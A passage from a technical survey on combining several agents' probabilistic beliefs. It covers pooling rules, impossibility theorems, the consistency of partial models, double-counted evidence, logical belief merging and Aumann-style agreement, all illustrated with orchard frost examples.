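| No alarm | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When the alarm sounds, a group that has already pooled its beliefs updates its probability of frost to 0.29/0.50 = 0.58. If each grower updates before pooling, A moves to 0.5 and B to 0.9, and the average is 0.70. Linear pooling therefore doesn't commute with conditioning, the ordinary way of updating on an event. A group that acts only above 0.6 would act only if the growers updated first, so someone who controls when the news arrives could control the decision. Geometric pooling gives 0.75 in either order.

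Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 how a group can fix this by changing the weights. The group multiplies each agent's weight by the probability the agent gave the evidence, then rescales. A gave the alarm a probability of 0.8 and B gave it 0.2, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the new average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Elkin and Pettigrew find this sensible, since A predicted the alarm better and so should have more influence. The group must then track every agent's weight and revise it after each new piece of evidence.

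Linear pooling can also make events dependent when every agent considers them independent. Suppose grower A gives frost and blight a probability of 0.8 each, grower B gives them 0.2 each, and both consider the two independent. A's probability that both happen is 0.64 and B's is 0.04, which average to 0.34. But the pooled probabilities of frost and blight are 0.5 each, so independence would require 0.25. Anyone using the pool would therefore treat blight as a sign of frost. Geometric pooling preserves independence in this example, but it can fail to do so when the model divides the combinations of frost and blight into finer states.

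Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner considered the new connections harmless because people would rarely be interested in them. Dietrich and List think a pool should preserve independence that reflects how causes work, but not independence that is a numerical coincidence.

### No rule has everything

Some of these conditions exclude one another. Consider five requirements:

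1. There are at least three states, and the rule accepts any probabilities the agents might have.
2. It respects unanimity.
3. The pooled probability of an event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event.
4. Pooling commutes with conditioning.
5. No agent is a dictator.

János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately McConway, proved that only linear pooling meets the first three conditions. Albert Madansky had shown in 1964 that linear pooling commutes with conditioning in every case only if one agent has all the weight. So no rule can meet all five conditions.

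The third requirement is more restrictive than it looks. A group might want to give a frost expert more weight on frost and a storm expert more weight on storms. Suppose a night can bring frost, a storm or neither, but not both. The frost expert gives frost a probability of 0.6 and a storm 0.3, while the storm expert gives them 0.2 and 0.5. If the group follows each expert entirely on that expert's subject, it gives frost 0.6 and a storm 0.5, which add up to 1.1.

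A group can also avoid the theorem's result by keeping its members' opinions as a set instead of reducing them to a single number. The growers could keep both of their whole distributions, with 0.6 and 0.8 as the probabilities of frost. Elkin and Pettigrew show that this method meets versions of all their axioms, including the preservation of independence. The set is enough to decide whether to cover the trees, because both numbers are above the threshold of 0.3, but it isn't enough for a decision with a threshold of 0.7. One badly informed member can also widen the set considerably by reporting a probability close to 0 or 1.

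### Merging beliefs and utilities

A group that acts together needs utilities as well as probabilities. It could merge its members' probabilities into one distribution and their utilities into one scale, then take the act with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, examined this procedure under four conditions:

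1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. Its utilities depend only on the members' utilities.
3. When the members' probabilities agree, the group adopts them.
4. If every member prefers one act to another, the group does too. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

They proved that the group's probabilities must then always be those of a single member.

Two growers who own a field together can show why compromise fails. A wants to plant apples and B wants pears, and frost tonight would not affect either crop. They could follow a frost rule, planting apples if frost comes tonight and pears if it doesn't, or draw lots with a 75 per cent chance of apples. A puts the probability of frost at 0.8, so A prefers the frost rule because it offers a better chance of apples than the lots. B puts it at 0.6, so B also prefers the frost rule, because it offers a 40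 per cent chance of pears, compared with 25 per cent from the lots.

Now suppose the group assigns frost a probability of 0.7 and its merged utilities favour apples. It then prefers lots with a 75 per cent chance of apples to the frost rule, which gives a 70 per cent chance. Both growers prefer the frost rule, so the group violates the Pareto condition. If its utilities favour pears, it violates the condition when the lots give a 65 per cent chance of apples. Both growers still prefer the frost rule, but the group prefers the lots because they give a 35 per cent chance of pears instead of 30. A group that is indifferent between the crops also violates the condition, because it has no preference between the frost rule and the lots.

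The same argument rules out any group probability strictly between 0.6 and 0.8. Probabilities below 0.6 or above 0.8 fail too. For example, if both growers want a prize and the group's probability of frost is 0.9, the group would rather have the prize depend on frost than on lots with an 85 per cent chance of winning, but both growers would prefer the lots. That leaves only B's probability, 0.6, and A's, 0.8.

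Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group merges beliefs and utilities separately. He assumes that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, that the members' beliefs and utilities differ enough in a technical sense, and that the group satisfies the Pareto condition. Under these assumptions, the group must copy one member's probabilities or one member's utilities.

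A stronger Pareto condition rules out even copying one member's probability. It requires the group to prefer an act if at least one member does and the others are indifferent. Suppose the group copies A's probability of 0.8, and the lots offer an 80 per cent chance of apples. A is then indifferent and B prefers the frost rule, so the group should prefer the frost rule too. But with a probability of 0.8, the group is indifferent, whatever its utilities. Lots with a 60 per cent chance of apples rule out copying B in the same way.

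### Agreement for opposite reasons

Most writers respond by giving up the full Pareto condition. Mongin argues for this directly, using cases of "spurious unanimity", in which people prefer the same act for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country could get a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to sweep away the traditional way of life, while the rest expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life alone. Mongin argues that the citizens' preference alone gives an outside organisation no reason to build the bridge. Its reasons have to come from the citizens' reasons, which conflict.

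Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of a duel between two men. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each is 85 per cent sure that he will win. Fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for both, so both prefer it. But averaging their beliefs gives each man a 0.5 chance of winning, and averaging their utilities gives −2 whoever wins, so the group prefers not fighting, which has a utility of 0. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel is wrong.

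Gilboa and colleagues respond to the impossibility theorems by applying the Pareto condition only to acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. This condition doesn't apply to the frost rule, because A expects apples with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, so the group may compromise on 0.7. They prove that their condition, stated for indifference, holds exactly when the group's probabilities and utilities are linear combinations of the members' probabilities and utilities, respectively.

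Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities determines how to merge disputed ones. The proof starts from an event that all members give a probability of 1/2. Each member is indifferent between "apples if it happens, pears if not" and the reverse, so the group must be indifferent too, and must therefore also give the event 1/2. Savage's assumption that agents can divide events as finely as they like then yields enough agreed events of this kind to determine the group's other probabilities. The theorem allows negative weights and dictators, but further conditions can exclude them.

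The restriction may exclude too much. A and B disagree about frost, but both want to cover their trees, and each would still want to if they agreed on a probability of 0.7. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose accepting a unanimous preference if some shared belief could justify it for every member. Covering the trees passes this test, but the duel fails because each man wants to fight only if his probability of winning is above 5/6, and under a shared belief the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

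In other cases the restriction excludes too little. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people can agree on a probability and still be wrong in a way that their combined information would reveal. In Mongin's urn, two people who both drew white balls each give "even" a probability of 0.1. Both would bet against it, and since they agree on the probability, the restricted condition requires the group to do the same. If they showed each other the balls, both would bet on "even" instead.

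Averaging beliefs linearly also brings back the problem with new evidence. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) gives the example of a duel in which the second man may have a superior weapon. The group uses equal-weight averages for both beliefs and utilities, and its expected utility for the duel is initially −0.75. The men then learn that there is no such weapon. If the group updated its earlier beliefs by Bayes' rule, its expected utility would be about 0.08, so it would favour the duel. If it instead averages the men's updated beliefs, its expected utility is −0.19, so it opposes the duel. Such a group can plan how to respond to news and then refuse to follow the plan when the news arrives. Dietrich adds that letting the weights depend on the members' current preferences does not solve the problem.

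Dietrich proves that a group can follow both expected utility and Bayes' rule if it averages utilities linearly and pools beliefs geometrically. When there are at least three states, no other way of merging preferences achieves this under two mild conditions. These are continuity and a weaker Pareto condition that applies only when the members agree on the probability of every event. The theorem concerns information that all members receive. When A and B reach probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 from separate evidence, this method gives the group 0.71, although their combined evidence supports 0.86.

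## Combining partial and conflicting models

Pooling rules require every agent to have a probability for every state on a shared list, which bounded agents rarely have. One grower may record cloud and frost while another records frost and blight, because neither has time to track everything. Anyone merging such models first needs to know whether any single distribution agrees with all of them.

### When partial models fit together

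Suppose grower A models cloud and frost, and grower B models frost and blight. Both put the probability of frost at 0.2. A gives a clear sky with frost a probability of 0.16, and B gives frost with blight 0.05. These models fit together, because we can multiply them and divide by the part they share:

P(sky, frost, blight) = P_A(sky, frost) × P_B(frost, blight) / P(frost)

For a clear, frosty night with blight, this gives 0.16 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.04. Other joint distributions also match both growers' probabilities, with values for this case ranging from 0.01 to 0.05. In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) show that the formula gives the joint distribution with the highest entropy. Here that means it adds no connection between sky and blight beyond what frost accounts for.

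A third model can make combining the models impossible. Suppose three agents each model a different pair of three yes-or-no variables. Each agent reports that its two variables always differ and that each is "yes" half the time. Each report is consistent on its own, and any two agents agree about the variable they share. But at least two of the three variables must always match, so no joint distribution fits all three reports. *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory* (2024) uses an example of this kind to show that agreement on shared variables does not guarantee that a joint distribution exists.

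In every state at least one pair matches, so the three probabilities of a match must add up to at least 1. If they are equal, each is at least one-third, and the agents would have to accept that each pair differs at most two-thirds of the time.

The mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev identified when models that agree on their overlaps must fit together. According to *Kochen-Specker Contextuality* (2021), he stated the theorem in 1959 and proved it in 1962. The models always fit if we can list the agents' groups of variables in an order where everything a new group shares with the earlier ones lies inside a single earlier group. We can then build the joint distribution by adding one model at a time with the formula above. If no such order exists, some set of models will agree on every overlap and still not fit together.

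A chain such as sky–frost, frost–blight, blight–price meets the condition. The triangle fails because its last pair shares one variable with the first pair and the other with the second. One can test any pattern by repeatedly crossing out any variable that appears in only one group and any group contained in another. The pattern is safe if everything disappears.

A group can also make an unsafe pattern safe by changing which variables each agent models. Suppose thirty variables form a ring and each agent models one neighbouring pair. If every agent also models the first variable, the ring becomes a row of overlapping triples, which meets the condition. Each agent then needs a table of at most eight entries instead of four.

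Checking whether models are consistent with one another can take too much computation. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) analyzes this problem for conditional probability tables that may come from different sources. Deciding whether any distribution satisfies all the tables is NP-hard, because each table can encode one statement from a logic problem, and the tables are consistent only if all the statements can be true at once. Calculating the exact degree of inconsistency is at least as hard as counting the solutions to such a problem.

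Linear programming, a standard method, can quickly check whether three agents' tables of probabilities fit together. But if the tables contain counts, such as how many trees had each combination of two properties, the joint table must contain whole numbers too. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that the problem is then NP-complete for every unsafe pattern, including the triangle, and that fast methods exist for safe ones.

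Even two agents can have incompatible models if they describe the same variables in opposite directions. Suppose A knows how often a frost alarm sounds with and without frost, and B knows how likely frost is after an alarm and after silence. If A's figures are 80 and 20 per cent, frost multiplies the odds of an alarm by 4/(1/4) = 16. In any joint distribution that fits A's figures, an alarm must also multiply the odds of frost by 16. If B gives frost a probability of 0.5 after an alarm and 0.1 after silence, the odds are 1 and 1/9, a factor of only 9, so no joint distribution fits both agents.

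Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studies this check when each side has many variables and each agent's model is a short program. With thirty yes-or-no variables on each side, there are about 10¹⁸ such comparisons to make. A single mismatch proves that the models conflict, but no known method gives a short proof of compatibility for every pair of compatible models. The problem is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a set of logical statements has no solution. If some probabilities can be zero, it is PSPACE-complete.

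Even if a joint distribution exists, it may be too large to write down. In one of Emerson's examples, each agent's rules are simple, but together they order the possible combinations in a chain where each is half as likely as the one before. With thirty variables on each side, the chain has over two billion combinations, and the last probability alone takes about two billion binary digits to write.

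### Counting the same evidence twice

Combining compatible models can still mislead if the agents learned from the same source, because it counts the shared evidence twice. If A and B both read the same report, and it raises their odds of frost from 1:1 to 4:1, multiplying their odds gives 16:1 instead of 4:1.

The correction is to divide by whatever the agents have in common:

merged odds = A's odds × B's odds / odds from the shared information

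Multiplying the two reported odds and dividing by the shared odds gives 4 × 4 / 4 = 4. If A also has private evidence that multiplies the odds by 2, and B has some that multiplies them by 1.5, they report odds of 8 and 6, and the merged odds are 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. This is correct if the private evidence is independent given whether frost occurs, because the shared odds times both factors is 4 × 2 × 1.5 = 12. Multiplicative pooling is the special case where the agents share only a prior.

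To apply the correction, the agents have to know what information they share. On a tree-shaped network, they can track this with little bookkeeping. Cutting any link splits a tree in two, so anything two neighbours have in common, apart from the prior, must have crossed the link between them. Each agent only has to remember, for each neighbour, what the two knew jointly after their last exchange, and divide by that when they next exchange information. Engineers call this method a channel filter.

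Dividing out shared information fails when the communication network contains a loop. Suppose A, B and C can all talk to each other, and only A has evidence, which multiplies the odds by 4. A tells B and C, and then B tells C. B and C have not exchanged anything before, so neither has a record of shared information to divide out. C therefore counts A's evidence twice and arrives at odds of 16 instead of 4. To avoid this, the agents would have to label every piece of evidence and pass the labels along, and the lists of labels would grow with the network.

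Repeated exchanges make the error much worse. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two agents that take turns sending each other their estimates and treat every message as independent. An estimate's precision is 1 divided by its variance (the average squared error), and the precisions of independent estimates add up. Suppose both agents start from the same thermometer reading, with a precision of 1. After the first message, the receiver believes its precision is 2. It sends its estimate back, and the other agent adds that 2 to its own 1 to get 3. The next two messages give 5 and 8. After ten messages and no new readings, the figure is 144, so the agent thinks its typical error is a twelfth of its true size.

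Covariance intersection is a cautious alternative for agents that don't know what they share. Instead of adding the precisions, it averages them. For a single quantity with variances v_A and v_B,

1/v = ω/v_A + (1 − ω)/v_B

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The merged estimate weights each agent's estimate by its term in this sum. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the result is never overconfident, whatever the unknown correlation between the errors, provided the original estimates were not overconfident themselves. It recommends the method for decentralised networks and for robots that reuse old maps.

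When agents estimate only one quantity, the best weight keeps the more accurate estimate. The method is more useful when each agent is more accurate about a different quantity. Suppose A's estimate of tonight's temperature has a variance of 1 at the east end of the orchard and 4 at the west end, while B's has a variance of 4 at the east end and 1 at the west end. With equal weights, the merged precision at each end is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so the variance is 1.6. Assuming independence would give a variance of 0.8.

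A grower could instead take A's figure for the east and B's for the west, each with a variance of 1. If the errors in those two figures tend to go in opposite directions, the estimated difference between east and west could have a variance of up to 4, whereas covariance intersection guarantees a variance of at most 3.2.

For normal distributions, this is the same calculation as geometric pooling. It also gives the right answer for the shared report, since √4 × √4 = 4. If A and B had seen independent reports, the right answer would have been 16, but they would still get 4. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) gives an example where the error bound from covariance intersection is far larger than necessary.

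Agents that know part of the correlation between their errors can combine estimates more precisely than covariance intersection allows. In split covariance intersection, they separate each error into a part they know is independent and a part that may be shared, and allow for correlation only in the second. Suppose two estimates each have a variance of 1, half of it independent. Covariance intersection leaves the variance at 1, and assuming independence lowers it to 0.5. The split method gives 0.75, which is correct if the other half of the error is the same for both agents. *Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to use components that the agents know are correlated, such as random disturbances that all of them observe.

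Voting has the same weakness, because it counts a piece of evidence once for each person who has seen it. Suppose three growers heard the same alarm, which multiplies the odds of frost by 4, and two others each have an independent reading that divides the odds by 4. The vote is three to two for frost. But if the odds were even beforehand, the combined odds are 4 × ¼ × ¼ = ¼, which is a probability of 0.2.

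Talking before the vote can increase the overcounting if people share only some of their evidence. Suppose five growers have independent evidence. Two have readings that multiply the odds of frost by 5, and three have readings that divide them by 4. All the evidence together gives odds of 25/64, or a probability of 0.28, and the growers correctly vote three to two against frost. If one of the two who expect frost then shares that reading with everyone, the three opponents move to odds of 5/4, and all five vote for frost. If all five had shared everything, they would all have voted against it.

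Adding voters can't correct for misleading evidence when they all draw on the same limited supply. In *You All Need to Hear This* (2026), each juror draws a few items at random from a common bag of evidence and adopts the opinion that most of them support. If 60 per cent of the bag favours the truth and each juror draws three items, a juror is right with probability 0.65, and the majority of a large jury is almost certainly right. But if 60 per cent of the bag is misleading, the majority is almost certainly wrong, because enlarging the jury only makes it more likely to adopt the opinion that most of the bag supports.

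### Merging as a decision

Dividing out shared information requires agents to know what they share, and Vorob'ev's theorem requires their models to agree where they overlap. Kárný and Guy, in *Sharing of knowledge and preferences among imperfect Bayesian decision makers*, propose a method for agents whose models are both partial and in conflict. Each agent treats merging as its own decision problem and solves it with fully probabilistic design. It does not model its neighbours in detail, which would take too many resources.

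In fully probabilistic design, the agent describes everything that it might do and that might happen as a behaviour b. Its model of the environment M and its strategy S together determine the probability of each behaviour, F(b) = M(b)S(b). Its aims are an ideal distribution I(b). It picks the strategy that minimises

D(F‖I) = Σ F(b) ln [F(b)/I(b)]

For example, suppose the alarm has sounded and frost has a probability of 0.5. The grower's ideal assigns equal probability to covering the trees and leaving them uncovered. In the ideal, frost has a probability of 0.5 if the trees are covered but only 0.02 if they are uncovered. Covering the trees has a divergence of 0 from the ideal, and leaving them uncovered has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.02) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.98), or about 1.27. The best strategy covers the trees with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹·²⁷), or 0.78. As in the free-energy model, the agent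 randomises unless its ideal rules out an option.

To merge several sources, the agent follows four steps:

1. It collects a distribution fₖ from each source k, and looks for a single distribution f that can stand in for all of them.
2. It sets a bound βₖ on how far each source may diverge from f. Since it is unsure which f is best, it holds a distribution over the candidates, and requires the expected value of D(fₖ‖f) to be at most βₖ.
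3. Among all the distributions over candidates that respect these bounds, it chooses the one that diverges least from its prior.
4. It uses the average candidate as the merged distribution.

The solution is short because D(fₖ‖f) depends on f only through the sum of −fₖ(b) ln f(b). Each bound has a multiplier λₖ, which is zero if the bound makes no difference and larger the more tightly it binds. Minimising the divergence from the prior plus the sum of λₖD(fₖ‖f) multiplies the prior for each candidate f by

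∏ f(b)^(Σₖ λₖfₖ(b))

An agent that had observed each state b exactly Σₖ λₖfₖ(b) times would multiply its prior by the same factor. Each source therefore acts like a batch of λₖ observations, divided among the states in the proportions it reports. If the prior is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice that works like a set of imaginary earlier counts ν₀(b), the average candidate is

f̂(b) = [ν₀(b) + Σₖ λₖfₖ(b)] / [Σ ν₀ + Σₖ λₖ]

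Suppose one source, with a weight of 3, assigns probability 0.9 to frost and 0.1 to no frost. Another, with a weight of 1, assigns 0.2 and 0.8, and the prior counts are (1, 1).

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Prior counts | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × (0.9, 0.1) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 × (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Merged probability | 0.65 | 0.35 |

These weights correspond to bounds of about 0.23 for the first source and 0.57 for the second, so the merged distribution has to stay closer to the source with the larger weight.

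The result is a linear pool with the prior as an extra member. Unlike an ordinary linear pool, it depends on the size of the weights as well as their ratio. With weights of 300 and 100, the prior hardly matters and the merged probability of frost rises to 0.72. The larger weights also make the agent more certain of this probability, reducing its standard deviation from 0.18 with the small weights to 0.02.

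The result also depends on the direction of the divergence. Minimising the weighted sum of D(f‖fₖ) instead of D(fₖ‖f) leads to geometric pooling, which gives 0.79 for these two sources without a prior, compared with 0.725 for the linear pool. Kárný and Guy chose D(fₖ‖f) because it measures how well f approximates what the source reported. It also ensures that the merged distribution never rules out a state that a source with positive weight considers possible.

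### Filling in the missing parts

A source that models only some of the variables can't supply a full distribution fₖ. Kárný and Guy fill in the missing part from the merged distribution. This gives the extension that diverges least from the merged distribution, but it also puts the merged distribution on both sides of the equation. The agent can look for a solution by starting with a guess and repeatedly substituting each result back in.

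Suppose one source says only that frost has a probability of 0.9, with a weight of 3. Another, with a weight of 1, says only that blight has a probability of 0.8 after frost and 0.1 otherwise. The prior has one count for each of the four combinations of frost and blight. If q is the merged probability of frost, the blight source contributes q for frost, because it has no opinion of its own:

q = (2 + 3 × 0.9 + 1 × q) / 8

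Starting from 0.5, the guesses are 0.65, 0.669 and 0.671, already close to the solution of 4.7/7. The agent would get the same solution without the blight source, so a source has no influence on a question it doesn't address. Similarly, the merged probability of blight after frost is about 0.58, between the prior's 0.5 and the blight source's 0.8. The agent can then send each source the part of the result about its own variables, so no source has to learn a larger model.

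The method also gives an answer when no joint model exists, as with the three agents who each say that their pair of variables always differs. If each agent has a weight of 4 and each of the eight states has one prior count, the merged distribution gives a probability of 0.1 to all three variables being equal and 0.6 to any given pair differing. As the weights grow, the probability that a given pair differs approaches two-thirds, the highest value that a joint distribution can give to all three pairs at once.

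*Fully probabilistic design for knowledge fusion between Bayesian filters under uniform disturbances* (2021) applies the same principle to two programs that each track a changing quantity. One program adopts the other's forecast without information about how it was produced, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the model it would have used alone.

The biggest gap in the method is the choice of weights. If the two sources in the table swapped weights, the merged probability of frost would fall from 0.65 to 0.42. The bounds βₖ determine the weights, but the agent still has to choose the bounds, and there is no obvious way to decide that a divergence of 0.23 is acceptable and 0.3 is not. A record of each source's past forecasts could help, if one exists.

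The formula also overcounts shared evidence. One source that reports 0.9 with a weight of 1 gives a merged probability of 0.63, but ten sources that repeat the same report give 0.83. Like any average, the formula undercounts evidence from independent sources. It is therefore better suited to merging conflicting descriptions of the same thing than to combining separate pieces of evidence.

Kárný and Guy ask whether their approach is the best one, how ambiguous its assumptions are, and how a network of agents would behave if all of them used it. *Implementable Prescriptive Decision Making* (Kárný, 2017) unifies the earlier versions for self-interested agents that have no facilitator and won't deliberate much over merging. But the sums run over every state, so an agent with many variables has to replace the merged distribution with a simpler one. Kárný and Guy recommend the one from which the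 merged distribution diverges least.

### Networks that lose their compact form

Belief networks stay small by leaving out unnecessary links, but merging several agents' networks can require links that every agent left out. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, prove that this can happen under any rule for merging beliefs that respects unanimity, has no dictator, and bases the relative probability of two states only on the agents' probabilities for those states. No such rule always preserves the independence of two variables that every agent considers independent.

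Even when agents agree that two variables are independent, linear pooling fails to preserve that independence, and geometric pooling can fail to preserve it once there is a third variable. Suppose two growers agree that frost and mould are independent, with a probability of 0.5 each, and that both can cause the crop to fail. They also agree on the risk of failure except when frost and mould occur together, when one puts the risk at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Geometric pooling gives less probability to states that the agents disagree about, so it multiplies the joint probability of frost and mould by 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6 before rescaling. The merged probability of frost is then 0.375 if there is mould and 0.5 if there isn't, so mould becomes evidence against frost even though the growers disagree only about the risk of crop failure.

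Pooling each table in the network separately would keep the structure, but the result depends on which way the arrows point. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two agents model the same pair of events. If both draw the arrow from the first event to the second, averaging their tables gives a probability of 0.300 that both events happen. If both reverse the arrow without changing their beliefs, the result is 0.333. Averaging the agents' joint distributions gives 0.36. Pennock and Wellman prove that every rule that pools the tables separately depends on the direction of the arrows in this way, unless it violates unanimity or has a dictator.

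Geometric pooling preserves the structure of Markov networks, which use links without arrows. Two variables need a link in the merged network only if at least one agent links them. Agents with belief networks can therefore drop the arrows, link any parents that share a child, and combine all the links.

The combined network may still be too dense to use. Suppose one grower thinks blight spreads only along the rows of a 30-by-30 orchard, and another thinks it spreads only along the columns. Each model is a set of separate chains with a treewidth of 1, so inference is quick. Together, their links form the full grid, which has a treewidth of 30, and inference then takes more computation than either grower can manage.

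Under linear pooling, a merged network that lost all its independence would be as large as the full joint distribution. The agents can avoid this by keeping their networks separate. When a question comes up, each agent computes its own probability for the event, and someone averages the answers. For a conditional probability, they average the agents' probabilities that the event and the condition both hold, then divide by the average probability of the condition. Each answer still requires inference in every network. Pennock and Wellman prove that computing even one entry of a merged table is NP-hard under linear pooling, including when all the networks have the same structure.

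### Merging statements instead of probabilities

Agents may also hold beliefs without probabilities, such as "there will be frost". *DA2 merging operators* (Konieczny, Lang and Marquis, 2004) studies ways of merging sets of such beliefs when they contradict each other. One common approach counts how many facts we would have to change in each possible state of the world to make it agree with each agent's beliefs. It then selects the states closest to the group as a whole.

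Suppose two growers believe that there will be both frost and blight, and a third believes that there will be neither.

| State | Changes needed for each grower | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and blight | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Frost only | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Blight only | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |

Minimising the total number of disagreements between the group's conclusion and its members' beliefs produces the majority's view. Minimising the largest number of disagreements with any one member spreads them evenly, and the group concludes that there will be either frost or blight but not both, which none of its members believed. Another approach combines all the statements and keeps the largest consistent subsets. Here it reaches no conclusion about whether either will occur, because it doesn't take into account how many growers hold each belief.

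Listing every state, as in the table, works only when there are few facts. Konieczny and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of these methods, a fast program with access to a solver for NP problems can determine whether the merged beliefs imply a given statement. Checking whether even one agent's beliefs imply a statement is already co-NP-complete, so merging adds fairly little difficulty.

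The loss is greater for agents who have kept their beliefs simple so they can reason quickly. Many programs use only Horn rules, which have the form "if these facts hold, then so does that one" or "these facts can't all hold". Programs can quickly work out what a set of these rules implies. All three growers' beliefs fit this form, but "frost or blight" does not, because it leaves open which of two conclusions holds. *Belief merging within fragments of propositional logic* (2014) shows that a typical distance-based method can merge Horn beliefs into a result that Horn rules can't express, and studies ways to adjust the result so that they can.

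Fast merging methods exist for restricted languages. *Exploring the rationality of some syntactic merging operators (extended version)* (2012) analyses several and finds that they violate some of the usual conditions for rational merging. Those conditions include treating two conflicting agents equally and accepting everything the agents believe when their beliefs don't conflict.

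## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Merging whole models takes a lot of communication and computation, even when the agents want the answer to only one question. They could instead tell each other their current probabilities for the event in question, revise them based on what they hear, and repeat. Ideal Bayesian agents who start from a common prior end up agreeing this way, often after far fewer messages than they would need to share all their evidence. A bounded agent can send such messages just as easily, but it may be unable to work out what the messages it receives imply.

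### Why ideal agents can't agree to disagree

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two agents and an event. It has three premises:

1. The agents have a common prior.
2. Each has updated it by Bayes' rule on its own private information.
3. Their resulting probabilities for the event are common knowledge.

The two probabilities must then be equal, even if the agents have seen entirely different evidence and neither knows what the other's opinion is based on.

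The proof starts by grouping the states of the world that an agent can't tell apart into cells. If the probabilities are common knowledge, there is a set of states made up of whole cells of A's and also of whole cells of B's. A gives the event a probability of p in each of A's cells in the set, and B gives it q in each of B's. A's probability given the whole set is an average of p's, so it is p. By the same argument, B's is q. Both agents calculate this probability from the same prior and the same set, so p = q.

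If agents tell each other their probabilities only once, those probabilities may not become common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that agents who keep announcing their updated probabilities always reach agreement if there are finitely many states. Suppose there are nine equally likely states, the true state is 1, and two agents are estimating the probability that the state is 3 or 4. Agent A knows only which of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state, and agent B knows only which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} does.

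| Report | What the other agent learns |
|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | The state isn't 7, 8 or 9 |
| B: 1/2 | The state is 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| A: 1/3 | The state isn't 4 |
| B: 1/3 | Nothing new |

A's second report repeats the first, yet it changes B's opinion. If the state had been 4, A would have worked this out from B's report of 1/2 and answered 1. B therefore learns from the repeated 1/3 that the state is not 4.

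To draw this conclusion, B has to know what A would have reported in every state. This is easy with nine, but thirty yes-or-no variables give over a billion states.

Conversations between ideal agents would also sound odd. In an example from *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005), Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that it is 90. Aaronson argues that Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, where most people would hope for 10 or 15. This average is taken over all the situations in which Alice would have said 90, and she may know more than that, which can lead her to expect a different answer. In the nine-state example, A knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and can therefore foresee that B will answer 1/2, not 1/3. The message bounds below rely only on the average.

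Most criticism of the theorem concerns the common prior. Aaronson retells a defence of it by Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, which argues that if two people's priors differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers and differ only in experience. Tracing the influences back far enough leaves only genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion that different genes would have reversed. But this argument assumes that at some time both people already had a probability for everything, which may never have been true of a bounded agent that builds its models as it goes.

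### Agreement without shared knowledge

Agents can agree while most of what they know stays private. Suppose a barn light has a switch at each end and is on exactly when both switches are in the same position. A sees one switch and B sees the other, and each switch is independently equally likely to be up or down. Whatever they see, both think the probability that the light is on is 0.5. They agree at once, and their reports reveal nothing about the switches, although they could work out whether the light is on by combining what they saw.

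In other cases, exchanging opinions works as well as sharing all the evidence. For example, independent evidence took the two growers, A and B, from 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.6. Once A reports 0.8, B can combine the odds and report 6/7, the answer they would have reached by sharing their evidence.

### How many messages it takes

To agree exactly, two agents may have to send each other everything they know. Aaronson therefore studies approximate agreement, where their estimates of some quantity between 0 and 1 are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. Agents who exchange estimates reach this after at most 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of how much each agent knows. With ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is 1,000 messages.

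The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate over all the states. When an agent hears a report and updates, the average square of its new estimate exceeds that of the reported estimate by the average squared difference between the two. In the nine-state example, A's first estimate is 1/3 in six states and 0 in three, so its average square is 2/27. The average square is 3/27 for B's reply and 4/27 for A's next report. It then stops rising because A and B agree in every state. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε² to the average square. The average square can't exceed 1, so the estimates can't keep differing this much for more than 1/(δε²) messages.

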